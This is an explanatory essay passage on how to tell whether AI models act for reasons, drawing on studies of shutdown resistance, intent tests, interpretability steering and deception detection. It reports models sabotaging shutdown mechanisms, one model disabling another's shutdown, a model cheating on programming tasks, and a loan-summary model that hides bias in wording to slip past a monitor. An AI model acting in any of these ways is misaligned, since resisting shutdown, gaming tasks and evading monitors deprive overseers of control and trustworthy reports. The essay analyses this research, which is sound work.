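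Other moves are harder to reconcile with the goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves towards the key could reflect a second goal or just a habit of approaching keys.

### Acting in order to bring something about

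A goal can fit someone's behaviour without being their reason for a particular action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means to act with the intention of causing an outcome. Roughly, an agent intended the outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. By the same reasoning, the assistant that deleted `old_backups` intended to free space but not to destroy the user's photographs. When someone has several reasons, none sufficient alone,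 Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make an alternative just as good.

This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and values. Ward and colleagues also give a version for observers who know neither, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its behaviour. The two versions agree for a system that always does what best serves its goals, however its circumstances change, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

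They tried the behavioural version on a program that plays CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by instructing it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints if the user's first message already mentioned a banana, but it still hinted if the message mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows that the model was not responding to just any fruit.

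Another demonstration went less well. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it made avoiding harm seem more important than being helpful. The added sentence meant that the user would know how to make the explosive whatever GPT-4 did, but it also drew attention to the danger. A message that named the explosive without saying that the user knew how to make it would help to separate these two effects.

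The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if a log fire has already warmed the room, so by this test it runs the boiler in order to warm the room. Ward and colleagues admit that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. The test can therefore help identify a system's reasons once we have grounds for thinking it has some, but it does not supply those grounds.

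Even with people, the test can lead an observer to mistake a cause for a reason. Davidson's unnerved climber would have held on if the other man had already been off the rope, so an observer applying the test would wrongly conclude that he let go in order to be rid of the weight. The original definition avoids this error because it applies to decisions, and the climber made none. An observer who sees only behaviour cannot exclude the case on those grounds.

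*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition and describes it as behavioural, not mentalistic. It then assesses intent at the level of design, so that an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This is sensible for deciding what developers are responsible for, but it shifts the question from the system's intention to the designer's. A mousetrap is built the way it is in order to kill mice, but that purpose belongs to the person who designed it.

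### Models that resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when told to "allow yourself to be shut down".

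One explanation is that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reanalysis by the company's interpretability team, tested another. The user had asked the model to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent this, so the model may not have known which instruction came first. The team ran a similar set-up 1,000 times in each of several versions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

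| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| The user says that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

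The 7% covers only runs in which the model immediately requested the next problem. The team counted anything else as a failure to comply, including trying to submit the answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. The improvement is still striking. o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

The models write out some reasoning before they act. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for survival.

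The reanalysis still gives an intentional explanation, not a mechanistic one, because it attributes the resistance to a goal and a belief. It says the model resisted because it wanted to finish the problems and misunderstood its priorities. The last version in the table tests whether the model's goal was to finish the problems or to survive, in the way Ward and colleagues propose. Once the model had submitted its answers, it had nothing left to gain from staying on except survival, and it did not resist.

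A commenter on the post objected that the result is worrying even without a survival drive, because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal and a capable system will tend to work this out whatever its task. On this view, the clearer instructions only outweighed that reasoning. A co-author replied that the model needed only to see that shutdown would stop it from completing this particular task, and that the experiment was no evidence that training had given it a general tendency to preserve itself.

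The reader and the author largely agree about why the model resisted. The reader is right that a model that reasons this way about maths problems may do so about other tasks, but as the author points out, this experiment gives no evidence of a goal that lasts beyond the task.

Clearer instructions have not always reduced resistance to shutdown. When Palisade told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", resistance mostly fell. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4, xAI's model, resisted more often, with its rate rising from 93% to 97%. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up, it worked less well than Google DeepMind's own wording.

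*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. An agent weighing its instructions might be expected to give the developer's at least as much weight as the user's. This result suggests that learned responses to the form of a prompt also have some influence.

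A stated task may not always be necessary for a model to sabotage a shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model, with which it had a history of friendly interaction, in 99.7% of trials. The researchers said that their prompts did not stress completing a task. A Google DeepMind team had found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts left out such language, so pressure to finish a task is a poor explanation of the new result. One alternative is loyalty to the other model. Another is that the history of friendship made the situation resemble a story in which a character rescues a friend.

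### Changing the state behind the words

The shutdown experiments varied what the models read, but researchers can also alter a model's activations directly to test whether an internal state that looks like a goal or an intention affects its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues altered a model's activations to represent the goal, or the model itself, as being on a different square. Changing a single layer had no effect on the model's moves; only changing every layer at once did. So they had found a map that fitted the model's behaviour, but had not established which internal states produced that behaviour.

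In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied what Claude says about its own intentions. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment but added the pattern of activity for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the word appeared. Claude now tended to accept the word as intentional and could invent a reason for having chosen it.

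The transcript was the same in both cases, so Claude's change of mind cannot have come from rereading the text and must have depended on an earlier internal state. This is better evidence of access to such states than Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, which described a method it had not used. But Claude's new answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The pattern for "bread" may also show only that the model was representing the concept of bread. To show that the pattern was an intention, researchers would need cases in which the model produces the word itself, and evidence that the pattern caused it to do so.

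Anthropic researchers reported in 2026 that Claude also has patterns of activity for emotion concepts that affect its behaviour. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. This supports the causal claim that something that works like desperation made the model cheat, but it does not show that Claude feels desperate.

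Desperation explains an action differently from a reason. When a student cheats in an exam, her reason is to pass, and her desperation explains why passing seemed more important than honesty. Intervening on the emotion pattern might similarly change how a model weighs its goals, or it might make cheating more likely without involving any goal, as fear can loosen a climber's grip. An increase in cheating alone does not distinguish these possibilities, so researchers could also check whether the model still cheats when it is certain to pass honestly.

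### Apes, opossums and actors

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams tried to teach apes to use language. Some apes learned many signs, and their trainers reported conversations with them. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that much of Nim's signing imitated or responded to what his teachers had just signed. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, risks repeating the mistakes of that period. They said the research relies on anecdotes, often lacks proper controls and hypotheses, and too readily describes behaviour in human terms.

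The criticism applies better to a single alarming transcript than to Google DeepMind's reanalysis, which had thousands of runs and compared versions that differed in a few respects. Unlike Nim's teachers, AI researchers can return a model to exactly the same starting point and change one sentence. The controls in the shutdown study supported an intentional explanation. Summerfield's criticism is therefore a good reason to run more controlled experiments, but not to give up intentional explanations.

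Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that to test a method for detecting deception, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. But to call something strategic deception, they must already know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and more trials alone will not settle that. Smith and colleagues think establishing these things is difficult at best, and that for present models there may sometimes be no definite answer.

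Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be like the opossum or the poker player. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

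A language model can mislead without intending to, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably has no plan to make Alice believe anything. Role play also makes intent hard to judge. Chatbots are usually reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. The model may then be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following an instruction to play a liar, just as an actor playing Iago isn't trying to deceive the actor playing Othello. A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be sincere both times.

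Such problems are worst in simple conversations, where the model only talks. We can compare what a man says about the ice on a pond with whether he walks on it. With a chatbot that has no tools, we can only compare what it says with other things it says, and we need to know its beliefs and goals to interpret those too. Tools help, because if an assistant reports that a folder is empty and then copies files out of it, we can compare the report with the action. But the difficulty remains, since the copying might also be part of a role.

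Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model in closely related situations, changing what it is likely to believe, and seeing how its actions change. They think that labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for current models but may not be enough for future ones. Google DeepMind's reanalysis used both methods and got the same result from each, which makes its conclusion more convincing than either method alone would have.

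### When a mechanism rules out a reason

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewards the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality. The model learns to describe the other applicants in more critical language, a hint that the second copy detects but the monitor misses.

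We could say that the model hides its discrimination to get past the monitor, or that training left it with a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think someone should check.

Researchers could tell the model that no monitor will read the summary. If it then mentions nationality openly, that favours the explanation that it wants to get past the monitor. They could also tell it that the monitor now penalises critical language. A model that wants to get past the monitor should look for another way to pass on the hint, while one with a habit should write as before. Neither result would be decisive, since a model with the goal might not believe the researchers, and a model with a habit might have learned different habits for different instructions. If the model also adapted to many unfamiliar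 instructions, a collection of habits would be less plausible.

Researchers could also find and suppress the features that represent the monitor. If this made the model mention nationality openly, and if the same features responded to what the model had been told about the monitor, then "it was trying to get past the monitor" and "these features changed its wording" could both be true of the same event. The features would be part of how the model took the monitor into account, just as the nerves that respond to where a ball goes are part of how the boy runs after it.

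Suppose instead that nothing about the monitor affected the wording, and that features for the applicant's nationality led directly to harsher adjectives. This mechanism would rule out the explanation by deception, because the wording would have been the same whatever the model believed about the monitor. Getting past the monitor during training would still explain why the habit exists, but it would not show that the model intended to deceive. A stick insect's shape likewise exists because it fooled birds, although no stick insect planned to fool them.
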